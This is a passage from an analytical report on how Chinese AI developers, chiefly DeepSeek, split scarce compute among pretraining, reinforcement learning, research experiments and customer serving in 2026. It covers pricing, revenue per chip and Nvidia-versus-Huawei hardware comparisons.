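Later results point the other way, towards RL. At the end of July, DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash with the same design and size as the April preview but more post-training. By its own account, the new version clearly beat the much larger V4-Pro preview on several agent and coding tests. V4.1-Flash also used established RL methods, and DeepSeek credits its post-training progress to more data, more tasks and more rollouts. For these coding and office tasks, more post-training helped more than using a model with nearly four times as many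 active weights.

V4.1-Flash still trails the largest models on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek now plans to scale pretraining and post-training together. That is sensible because its RL budget, at least for V3.2, was only a little over 10% of its pretraining budget, far below the equal split xAI reached with Grok 4.

The knowledge gap may also shrink without a larger run. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, before any post-training, matches the pretrained V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the estimated pretraining FLOP. It credits better training data, and it also added a separate memory of 196 billion weights, of which the model reads only a few at a time. DeepSeek's diagnosis at the time of V3.2 seems right about the gap but incomplete about the remedies, because better data and design are alternatives to more FLOP. Finding those improvements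 takes experiments.

### The leaked remarks of Liang Wenfeng

In July 2026, during DeepSeek's first fundraising from institutions, its founder Liang Wenfeng answered investors' questions for about four hours. A transcript then spread online. Cunningham cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused a follow-on round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests the meeting took place but doesn't confirm the numbers in the transcript.

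According to the transcript, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (its Blackwell generation). Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for inference but estimates that large training runs would need eight to ten Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. By that estimate, the 16,000 chips would equal 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips for pretraining.

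Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's paying customers process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that its fleet could handle 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran V4-Flash. Running the larger Pro model on every chip would cut this to 3.1 to 4.8 trillion. The fleet could therefore plausibly handle the paid traffic and much of the RL, which is mainly inference, though the traffic estimate leaves out the free chat service.

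Pretraining is harder to fit alongside other work. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips would take about 49 days to complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 16,000 would take about two months to repeat V4-Pro's pretraining, leaving none for customers or research. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it still seems to reserve for its most important runs.

This agrees with what visitors heard at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips abroad, which they access through partners. Adapting models to Chinese chips also takes engineers' time, which counts of chip-hours don't include.

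### Final runs as a share of research spending

DeepSeek's published hours cover only the runs that produced its models, while MiniMax's and Z.ai's filings also cover other research compute. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research compute over a year with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models it released. Companies pay for runs months before release, so Denain and Wu matched the spending with models that came out one quarter later.

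They converted FLOP to dollars with their cost formula, assuming rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. To see how much the assumptions mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with prices and utilisation drawn at random from their ranges.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
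| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs therefore took roughly $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. The share of spending on final runs is least certain for MiniMax because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. That figure is a little too low because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them. For Z.ai, the research total counts only fees to outside computing providers. If Z.ai trained its released models on rented chips, adding the company's own hardware would lower the share of final runs further.

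DeepSeek may also have spent most of its compute on work other than the final training run. If the $5.6 million for V3's final run was between 9.6% and 22.6% of the compute spending on the model, the total was $25 million to $58 million. Cunningham likewise expects the final run to take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a large model.

Like the earlier OpenAI estimate, these percentages are shares of spending, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. The rest of the spending covers synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments.

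### Why new chips may go to experiments first

The rule for dividing training compute between pretraining and RL also works for final runs and experiments. At the best split, each use's share of compute is proportional to the gain from increasing its compute tenfold. If Z.ai's 12.3% share for final runs was the best split, a tenfold increase in compute for experiments would help about seven times as much as a tenfold increase for final runs. For MiniMax, the ratio would be a little over three to one. Extra compute would be divided in the same proportions, so Z.ai would use about 12 of every 100 new units for final runs and 88 for experiments.

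Experiments take so much compute partly because theory doesn't yet predict good settings, especially for RL. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes running each post-training stage several times to find the right settings. Testing also took compute, because the developers repeatedly evaluated intermediate versions and a reasoning model writes a long answer to every test question.

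Small trials can also mislead. In the ScaleRL experiments, one recipe failed only after 6,000 GPU-hours. Testing ten settings for a tenth of the final run's length each takes as much compute as the run itself, and some faults still won't show up. A developer that moves to larger runs needs larger trials as well.

A successful experiment improves later models too. If DeepSeek's comparison of V4.1-Flash with V4-Pro is right, better data and design saved about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, more than V3 used in total. V4.1-Flash also activates only a third as many weights per token, so it takes less compute to serve. A larger final run of the old design would have improved only one model, which would have taken more compute to serve.

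Another reason, a practical one, is that chips usually arrive in batches, and a developer can start small experiments on the first batch. A large pretraining run needs thousands of identical chips with fast links between them for weeks.

This last point can also favour a larger final run. Z.ai could have doubled its spending on final runs by cutting everything else by 14%. It may have preferred the experiments, or it may have had no cluster large enough for a bigger run. New chips that form one large, uniform cluster remove that obstacle, and a developer with a well-tested recipe should then use them for the larger run it could not do before.

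Developers behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from published methods or train on the output of stronger models. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs, which fits this idea. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of extracting. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think estimates for three companies, with such wide error bars, can't show whether the idea is right.

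Spending on experiments is also much larger than any RL budget DeepSeek has disclosed. Raising V3.2's minimum RL budget tenfold would take about 2.4 million more H800-hours, or $4.8 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. Z.ai spends that much on research compute in about eight days. The cost of the final RL run is therefore unlikely to keep a Chinese developer from doing more RL. The bigger obstacles are probably finding a training recipe that stays stable for ten times as long, making enough suitable tasks and serving the longer answers.

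### Models that build tasks for the next model

DeepSeek already uses its own models to help make tasks. For V3.2, it assembled about 85,000 agent tasks, many with the help of agents running on those models.

For programming, DeepSeek collected millions of reported bugs and their fixes from GitHub and filtered them. An agent then installed each program and its dependencies and ran its tests. DeepSeek kept a task only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. This produced 24,667 tasks.

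To make search tasks, DeepSeek had one agent explore an obscure subject on the web and write a question about it. Several other agents tried to answer it, and a checking agent kept the question only if the recorded answer was right and all the attempts were wrong. DeepSeek gathered 50,275 search tasks in all.

A third kind of agent created small environments, such as a database of hotels and restaurants for planning a trip. It wrote the tools for using the database, a simple task, a solution and a program to check answers, then gradually made the task harder. DeepSeek discarded tasks that V3.2 failed in all 100 attempts, since a model can't learn from a task it never solves. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

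These tasks are difficult. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek's earlier V3.2-Exp solved 12% at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62%. A model that DeepSeek trained with RL only on the invented environments improved on three outside tests of tool use, but one trained only on programming and search tasks did not. Epoch AI had warned that RL might stall for lack of suitable problems. Developers can use inference to create more of them this way, at least where a program can check the result.

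Making the tasks doesn't have to take much compute. If DeepSeek had attempted each of the 85,000 tasks 100 times, at 50,000 tokens per attempt, it would have used 425 billion tokens. The Huawei fleet in the leaked transcript could process that many in less than an hour, by Cunningham's estimate for V4-Flash. RL on the finished tasks takes far more compute, because the model attempts them repeatedly as its weights change.

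DeepSeek's agents do a narrower job than a researcher, because people still decide which kinds of task to make and what to train. Anthropic seems to use agents more widely. Its filing counts the company's own use of Claude, along with training and research, in the roughly two-thirds of compute that does not serve customers. OpenAI has run 10,000 agents on a single mathematics problem. If Chinese developers do the same, their agents will need the same inference chips that serve their customers. DeepSeek built V4's rollout system to tolerate interruptions, which should let research run on some of those chips when customer demand is low.

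## Service shortages at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in 2026

In 2026, Chinese AI developers had few chips left for research after serving their customers. In January, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen language models, told a conference in Beijing that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said OpenAI and others were putting huge amounts of it into research on the next generation of models, while in China meeting daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute". eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) took the quotation from the South China Morning Post.

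Lin was complaining that Alibaba could not do some research because it put customers first. If serving took 80% of its compute, Epoch AI's allocation rule would favour moving chips into training, but Alibaba would have to turn customers away to do that.

When DeepSeek launched V4 in April, it priced Pro at up to 12 times as much as Flash, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Reuters report in Geo News, 2026). The shortage also limited how much traffic the Pro service could handle, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). DeepSeek expected Pro's price to fall significantly in the second half of the year, once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes (machines that link many chips into one) "ship at scale" (Reuters report in The Standard, 2026).

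The models' design only partly explains why Pro's price is 12 times Flash's. Pro uses about 3.8 times as many active weights per token and needs 5.6 times as much memory to hold its weights. The rest of the gap came from either scarcity or a commercial choice.

In August, APIYI (2026), which resells access to DeepSeek's models, told customers that it would charge DeepSeek's peak price around the clock. It explained that it sent requests to the more expensive clouds of BytePlus (part of ByteDance) and Alibaba when DeepSeek's own service was short of capacity. APIYI had an interest in justifying a high price, but it also had direct experience of how often DeepSeek's service ran out of capacity.

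Other Chinese developers also rationed their services, with Fortune (2026) reporting in April that they were raising prices and ending subscriptions with unlimited use. Global Times lists Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, among the developers that changed their prices during the year under pressure from demand and costs. *Why Everyone in China Wants an AI Inference Chip* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) cites a report that daily use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model on Vercel, an American platform for developers, rose 27-fold in the first week. That figure exaggerates the extra load because a new model starts with almost no use. Z.ai has since opened preliminary talks with Chinese chip designers about a processor for its own models, which suggests that it expects serving to remain a large expense.

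Dong Longfei, a senior executive at the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, also told Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, that demand for computing power exceeded supply. His company sells chips, so he has an interest in saying this. He explained that models had grown from hundreds of billions of weights to trillions, and that agents had pushed the text a model can take in from 256,000 tokens to a million or more.

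### DeepSeek's price changes

DeepSeek cut Pro's price by 75% three days after launch, made the cut permanent in May, and then raised the price in August. The table gives prices in yuan per million tokens. Uncached input is text that the server has to process from scratch, unlike the start of a prompt that it has already processed and stored.

| V4-Pro price | Uncached input | Output |
|---|---|---|
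| At launch in April | 12 | 24 |
| After the 75% cut | 3 | 6 |
| From 17 August, off-peak | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| From 17 August, peak | 9 | 27 |

The 1,100% in Caixin Global's *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro and raises API prices by as much as 1,100%* (2026) is the increase in the peak price of cached input, from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan. The peak price of output rose 350%. Both increases are measured from the discounted price. Compared with the April launch price, peak output costs 12.5% more and peak uncached input costs 25% less.

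Peak hours run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. A customer who used Pro evenly throughout the week would pay an average of 16.3 yuan per million output tokens, about a third less than at launch.

Flash had no such discount to reverse, so its price increase was real. A million output tokens cost $0.28 in April and $1.32 at peak in August, or $0.66 off-peak. At the August prices, Pro costs three times as much as Flash, down from 12 times. Three times is slightly less than the ratio of their active weights, so Pro no longer carries an extra charge for its size, mainly because Flash became so much more expensive. This fits a shortage that began with the chips good enough to run Pro and later spread to serving in general, though a company that simply started pricing by cost would arrive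 at the same ratio.

DeepSeek also limited simultaneous requests to 500 for Pro and 2,500 for Flash, presumably per account, according to its price list. In September it announced that it would answer all Pro requests with the new V4.1-Flash, but it dropped the plan before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The switch would have cut the arithmetic per output token by about two-thirds, but some customers would have got a model with less knowledge.

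### The next chip at peak hours

DeepSeek said it introduced peak prices to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Electricity companies charge more at busy times for the same reason. A power station or a chip costs about the same to own whether or not it runs, so extra capacity is worth most when existing capacity is full.

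Count the revenue from one fully used off-peak hour as 1 unit. The next serving chip then brings in

weekly value = 35 × 2 × a + 133 × 1 × b

where a and b are the fractions of the chip's peak and off-peak time that additional customers would fill. If customers are waiting at all hours, a and b are both 1 and the chip brings in 203 units. If they wait only at peak times, b is 0 and the chip brings in 70, about a third as much. The other 133 hours, 79% of the week, then cost nothing in lost sales and could go to RL rollouts or small experiments.

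DeepSeek's chips are probably not that idle at night. Its off-peak output price more than doubled in August, and evening in Beijing is morning in the United States, where many developers use its models. But any difference between day and night demand is a reason to use new chips for more than one purpose rather than dedicate them permanently to one.

The calculation assumes that customers would buy the extra tokens at the posted price. According to media reports cited by Global Times, Liang Wenfeng has said that raising prices by 50% or even doubling them would hardly change how many tokens customers use, and that further cuts would bring in little extra demand. If he is right, the value of another chip depends on whether customers are queueing at the current price. If they are, the chip is worth the full price of all the tokens it generates. If not, DeepSeek could find buyers for the extra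 tokens only by cutting prices for everybody, and its total revenue would fall because demand would barely grow.

APIYI's notice suggests that there was a queue in August. If the unserved customers hardly respond to price, the posted price would also understate what the next token is worth to them. But Liang's remark concerns total use, and a customer who would never drop a job may be willing to run it in the evening. Peak prices can therefore spread use across the day even if they don't reduce the total.

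### How V4 gets more from each chip

DeepSeek had already reduced the computation and memory needed per token. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, the paper on V4, reports that with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic and 10% as much key-value cache per token as V3.2.

Most of the saving comes from compressed attention, in which the model keeps a condensed record of earlier text and looks up only part of it for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes several smaller savings. The step that selects what to look up runs in 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 8-bit, and it selects fewer entries than in V3.2, which helps with shorter texts. The cache stores most of its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which nearly halves its size. At a million tokens, the cache needs about 2% of the space of a common older design. Lower precision explains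 only a factor of two, so the rest of the design must explain a factor of about 25.

If arithmetic were the only limit, doing 27% as much of it per token would let the same chips generate 3.7 times as many tokens. If cache memory were the limit, they could hold ten times as many long conversations. But few requests are a million tokens long. Attention is a small part of the work on short texts, and V4-Pro has about a third more active weights than V3.2, so it may need more arithmetic per token than V3.2 for those texts.

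*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that lengthening the model's context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic for each output token by only a quarter. Yotta Labs puts the model's cache at 890 bytes per token, roughly a quarter of V4-Flash's, so a conversation of a million tokens takes up less than a gigabyte.

A better model design gives savings like these only once, and continued growth in demand can absorb them within a year. Tech Buzz China cites government figures that put China's daily use at over 140 trillion tokens in March, 40% more than at the end of 2025. At that pace, use grows 3.7-fold in about a year. ByteDance alone was processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June, ten times as many as a year earlier, a pace that gives 3.7-fold growth in about seven months.

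DeepSeek also uses part of the saving to support longer contexts. The V4 paper presents the saving as a way to make million-token contexts routine, which lets agents work on longer tasks and use more compute on each one. This extra compute use doesn't depend on lower prices attracting more customers, so it is consistent with Liang's view that price cuts do little to increase demand.

Better serving software also increases the output of each chip. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that DeepSeek raised the output of each of these Huawei chips from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, a factor of 2.75, without changing the hardware. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* reports that one DeepSeek cluster was handling 155 trillion tokens a day in October. In the leaked transcript, Cunningham's July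 estimate for the fleet was 11 to 17 trillion, so capacity seems to have grown greatly in three months.

The two figures probably count different things. An agent sends the whole history of its work with every step, and the server reads most of that from its cache. DeepSeek later reported that 97.2% of input came from the cache on one of its Huawei systems. If the same was true of the October cluster, it had to process only about 4 trillion tokens of new input a day. Yotta Labs still listed peak prices for V4.1-Flash that month, though they were lower than V4-Flash's earlier peak prices, by 9% for output and 32% for uncached input.

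### Revenue per card-hour

On 1 December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, along with measurements from live traffic. IT Home's *国产算力换挡提速* reports that requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, and that the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second. DeepSeek put revenue at 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at off-peak prices.

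Over a year that gives

118 yuan × 24 hours × 365 days = 1,033,680 yuan

or about 1.03 million yuan ($154,000) per card. This is a ceiling at off-peak prices, and it assumes that every hour is as busy as the one DeepSeek measured. It measured during the afternoon rush, according to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*. With peak prices for the 35 weekly peak hours, a card that stayed equally busy would bring in about 1.25 million yuan. In practice, quiet nights and weekends probably reduce revenue by much more than peak prices add to it.

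The cache hit rate also affects how much revenue a card earns. At a hit rate of 97.2%, the server reads about 35 tokens from the cache for each one it processes. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of the normal input price for cached tokens, so those 35 add about 70% to the revenue from the processed token. At a hit rate of 90%, the server would read only nine cached tokens for each processed one, which would add 18%. A customer who sends a new document each time therefore brings in less revenue for the same amount of work by the card than an agent that repeats the same history.

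DeepSeek also does not charge for everything. In March 2025 it published a similar calculation for V3 and R1, which put theoretical revenue at $562,027 a day and chip rental at $87,072. According to Capital Brief, DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because its website and app were free and developers paid less at night. If the average hour were half as busy as the one in December, and a third of the traffic were free, a card would bring in about 345,000 yuan a year instead of 1.03 million.

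Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek's revenue figures leave out the purchase price of the chips, electricity and maintenance, so outsiders can't tell how profitable the cards are. DeepSeek gave a figure of 318.1 yuan per hour for an unnamed competing chip, which observers generally take to be one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Huawei card's revenue was 37% of that, a ratio that better reflects how many customers each chip can serve than which one is the better purchase.

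### An order for 160,000 chips

In September, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre under construction in Inner Mongolia (summarised in TechNode, 2026). That is ten times the allocation of Huawei chips mentioned in the leaked transcript. DeepSeek would use the cards for inference and has no current plans to train on them. They would make up only part of the site, which DeepSeek plans to expand to about a gigawatt of electrical power. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the plan when Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* covered it.

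At the December rate, 160,000 cards would bring in at most 165 billion yuan a year. That is a third of the 500 billion yuan valuation at which DeepSeek was seeking to raise money in August, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. Earning that much would require a vast increase in paying traffic, and DeepSeek might have to cut its prices long before the last card arrived, so the average revenue per card-hour in 2026 is a poor guide to the value of the 160,000th card.

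Huawei can make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs this year because it lacks parts such as advanced memory, and filling the order could take more than a year, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. Epoch AI also identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacle to Huawei's production. DeepSeek has to compete for the supply with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which were all asking Huawei for chips in the days after V4's release.

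The order is the clearest evidence of how DeepSeek wants to use its next Chinese chips. It is weaker evidence about chips in general, since DeepSeek still relies on Nvidia for training and might use new Nvidia chips differently. DeepSeek was also exploring its own inference chip in July, according to Tech Buzz China.

### From serving to better models

Serving can also help a developer build a better model later, most obviously by bringing in revenue. Global Times reports that Liang's standard is to recover the cost of equipment in about ten months. At that rate, a card that lasted four years at constant prices would bring in almost five times its purchase price, before electricity and staff costs, and DeepSeek could spend the surplus on research.

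Prices won't stay constant for four years, and DeepSeek is short of chips as well as money. It raised 50 billion yuan from investors in June and soon sought another 50 billion. Huawei can't make chips fast enough to fill its orders, so extra revenue may do little more than let DeepSeek outbid other buyers. Revenue helps more with chips that a company can rent abroad. It also helps a company raise money, since investors presumably care how many people pay for the product.

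Engineering done for serving also helps training. Software that gets 2.75 times as many tokens from each card should also speed up RL rollouts. DeepSeek tested its improvements on live traffic at a scale few research experiments reach. The gain is probably smaller in RL, because it depends on requests resembling those from DeepSeek's customers, and it does little for pretraining.

There is less evidence that usage data helps. A developer can learn from customers' requests what people want and where the model fails, and could turn some of those requests into training tasks. But DeepSeek made V3.2's agent tasks without help from customers. User data may matter more for work that no program can check, because whether a person accepted the answer can serve as a score.

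DeepSeek's statements conflict on how likely it is to keep its customers. Liang's claim that demand hardly responds to price suggests that customers are loyal, but switching to another developer's model often requires changing only one or two lines of code. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.50 per million output tokens, below V4.1-Flash's off-peak price of $0.60. A customer who hits a limit on a weekday morning can try a competitor within minutes and may not come back.

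These benefits take time, while the harm to research is immediate. At the January conference, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said China needed to put more of its resources into basic research and less into deployment. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, hoped that young researchers would make breakthroughs if the pressure to deliver products constantly eased. Both have an interest in research budgets, but their view matches Lin's account of what serving had already displaced.

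### Open weights and commercial strategy

Despite these shortages, DeepSeek may not need more serving chips, because its weights are public and other companies can serve its models. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud both offered V4 on the day of its release at DeepSeek's own prices, Tencent through servers in China and Singapore. Yotta Labs sells V4 Pro output at a flat $2.97 per million tokens, a quarter below DeepSeek's peak price. Customers that DeepSeek can't serve at busy times can get the same model elsewhere, which would be impossible with a closed model. DeepSeek could then use its own chips for research.

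Moving requests to other clouds largely works for customers outside China. Inside China, the other clouds draw on the same limited supply of chips, and Alibaba was already struggling to meet its own demand in January. Sending DeepSeek's requests to Alibaba relieves DeepSeek but does not add to the country's capacity.

The newest models are also harder for others to run. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion total weights and takes about 510 gigabytes to store, so Yotta Labs estimates that it needs a server with eight GPUs, where V4-Flash needed two. DeepSeek published its serving software but not the parts that manage the cache and balance the load, which it said are tied to its internal systems. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*, DeepSeek gives 128 GPUs as the smallest efficient installation. A small host could run the model on fewer, but it would serve fewer customers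 per chip than DeepSeek does.

When another company serves DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek avoids part of the shortage, but the other company keeps the revenue and the record of how people used the model. DeepSeek gains a wider reputation and perhaps outside improvements to its software.

Price changes are also ambiguous evidence of scarcity. A company short of chips would not normally cut its price by 75% within days of launch, and, as Digital Pakistan noted, DeepSeek did not say whether better supply from Huawei had made the permanent cut possible. Analysts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* saw the cut as a way to attract developers, whose use would spread DeepSeek's fixed costs and allow further cuts. By August, DeepSeek had customers who depended on it and was again seeking investment, so it had reasons other than a chip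 shortage to raise prices. Morgan Stanley, cited by Global Times, described the year's price rises across China as healthier commercialisation, with average output prices in the second quarter 80% above those of early 2025.

This explanation accounts well for the overall level of prices, but less well for DeepSeek's April warning, which came before the company had any price rise to justify. The 75% discount that followed is also more consistent with a shortage than it first appears. If demand responds as little to price as Liang believes, the discount would have reduced DeepSeek's revenue without adding much load.

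A company would raise prices on weekday mornings and afternoons, when business customers work, whether its chips were full or it only wanted to charge those customers more. The limits on simultaneous requests and APIYI's need for other suppliers are better evidence of a shortage, because a developer with spare chips has little to gain from turning paying customers away.

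## Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend 950: which chips go to training and which to serving

DeepSeek reportedly plans to serve customers on 160,000 Huawei chips, and it still relies on Nvidia for training. The hardware partly explains this split. Huawei's chips are far behind Nvidia's in arithmetic speed and in the software and networks that pretraining needs, but the gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which limits decoding. A developer with both can therefore gain by training on Nvidia's chips and serving on Huawei's. The choice is less clear for Nvidia's H200, an older chip that the United States allowed Chinese companies to buy in 2026, because how well it serves customers depends heavily on the model.

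### Six chips compared

| Chip | 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Break-even point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 96 | 4.0 | 75 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 410 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.5 | 128 | 3.2 | 470 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1.0 | 128 | 1.6 | 625 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1.0 | 144 | 4.0 | 250 |
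| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 5.0 | 288 | 8.0 | 625 |

The last column is arithmetic speed divided by memory bandwidth, and a low figure suits decoding.

The H200 figures come from Nvidia's datasheets, as quoted in GMI Cloud's *How to Evaluate AI Inference Platform Performance in 2026*, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* gives the same memory and bandwidth. The Ascend 950 figures come from Epoch AI. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists 16-bit speeds for the 910C and the B300. The table doubles these speeds because chips usually do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast. The H20's speed is calculated from ChinaTalk's figure of about 0.15 H100s per H20, and its memory figures come from Nvidia.

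Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H200's to meet the American limit, but kept most of the memory bandwidth, which the rules did not restrict at the time.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor. The two versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor with different memory. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which came later in the year.

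Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill. Reading a long prompt takes far more operations per byte than the break-even point of any chip in the table, so a 950PR can do it as fast as a 950DT. Decoding is slower on the 950PR, which has only 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth. A developer can therefore use 950PRs to read the prompts and pass the key-value cache to 950DTs, which write the answers.

The memory shortage also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. DeepSeek's order alone would take half of the 950DTs. Epoch AI counts this output as 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, the same chips equal about 1.15 million H100s. That figure may be a little high, because Epoch AI expects most of the 950DTs to have 96 GB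 of memory instead of 144, and they may be slower too.

### What a weak chip loses in training and in serving

The table below compares each chip with the H200. Arithmetic speed is a rough measure of how fast a chip pretrains a model, and memory bandwidth is a rough measure of how fast it decodes.

| Chip | Arithmetic, relative to H200 | Memory bandwidth, relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15% | 83% |
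| Ascend 910C | 76% | 67% |
| Ascend 950PR | 51% | 33% |
| Ascend 950DT | 51% | 83% |
| B300 | 253% | 167% |

The H20 is 85% slower than the H200 in pretraining but only 17% slower in decoding. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are about as fast as H200s in arithmetic. Doing the same work in the same time would take about 13,700 H20s.

In practice the gap in pretraining would be even wider. Thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results at every step, so a run on seven times as many chips needs a much larger network, and more of the chips are idle while they wait for data. A serving system can run many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips, so adding copies doesn't slow down the others.

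Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia's NVLink connection can move 900 GB per second per chip, over ten times as fast as the common standard used with the 910C. Huawei has since developed its own connection, which has less than half of NVLink's bandwidth. Huawei makes up some of the difference by joining more chips into one fast group, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system against 72 in Nvidia's current racks. Epoch AI considers systems like CloudMatrix arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

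Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000. If a B300 costs $40,000, it provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese developer that buys 950DTs therefore gives up much less performance per dollar in decoding than in training.

Huawei's software keeps its chips from performing as well as these specifications suggest. CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, which Blablová and Rahman describe as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% its specifications suggest. The gap is wider in large training runs, where Cunningham estimates that it takes eight or ten Huawei chips to match one Blackwell chip, rather than about four.

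Other Chinese chipmakers also concentrate on inference. In November, Iluvatar CoreX published tests in which its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected inference jobs, including some with long contexts, according to DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026). The company chose the tests, so they are weak evidence of how the chip performs in ordinary use. Its choice of inference is still informative, because Chinese chips have the best chance of matching imported ones there.

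### Epoch AI's inference index

The gap between older and newer chips isn't always smaller in serving than in training. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when the users are AI agents. In the test load, each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the work.

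On this measure, one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in 72-chip racks, has as much capacity for serving agents as eight H200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is only about two and a half times as fast as one H200.

Much of the difference probably comes from memory. Take a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, stored in 4 bits each:

memory for weights = 1.6 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 800 GB

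A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory. After one copy of the weights, about 330 GB remain for the caches of all its conversations, or 41 GB per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 GB and also needs only one copy, which leaves about 277 GB per chip, nearly seven times as much. The chips can share one copy because fast links join all 72 of them, compared with only eight in an H200 server.

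How well older chips serve a model therefore depends heavily on the model's size. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash takes up about 510 GB, which leaves an H200 server 77 GB per chip for caches and reduces the rack's advantage in spare memory to about 3.6 times. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which need 1,400 GB at 4 bits and do not fit in one H200 server. NVIDIA, which sells the racks, reports the same pattern, with the GB300 rack producing up to 15 times the H200's output per megawatt on V4-Pro and up to 80 times on Kimi K3. Those are best cases, and they also reflect the newer chips' better energy efficiency.

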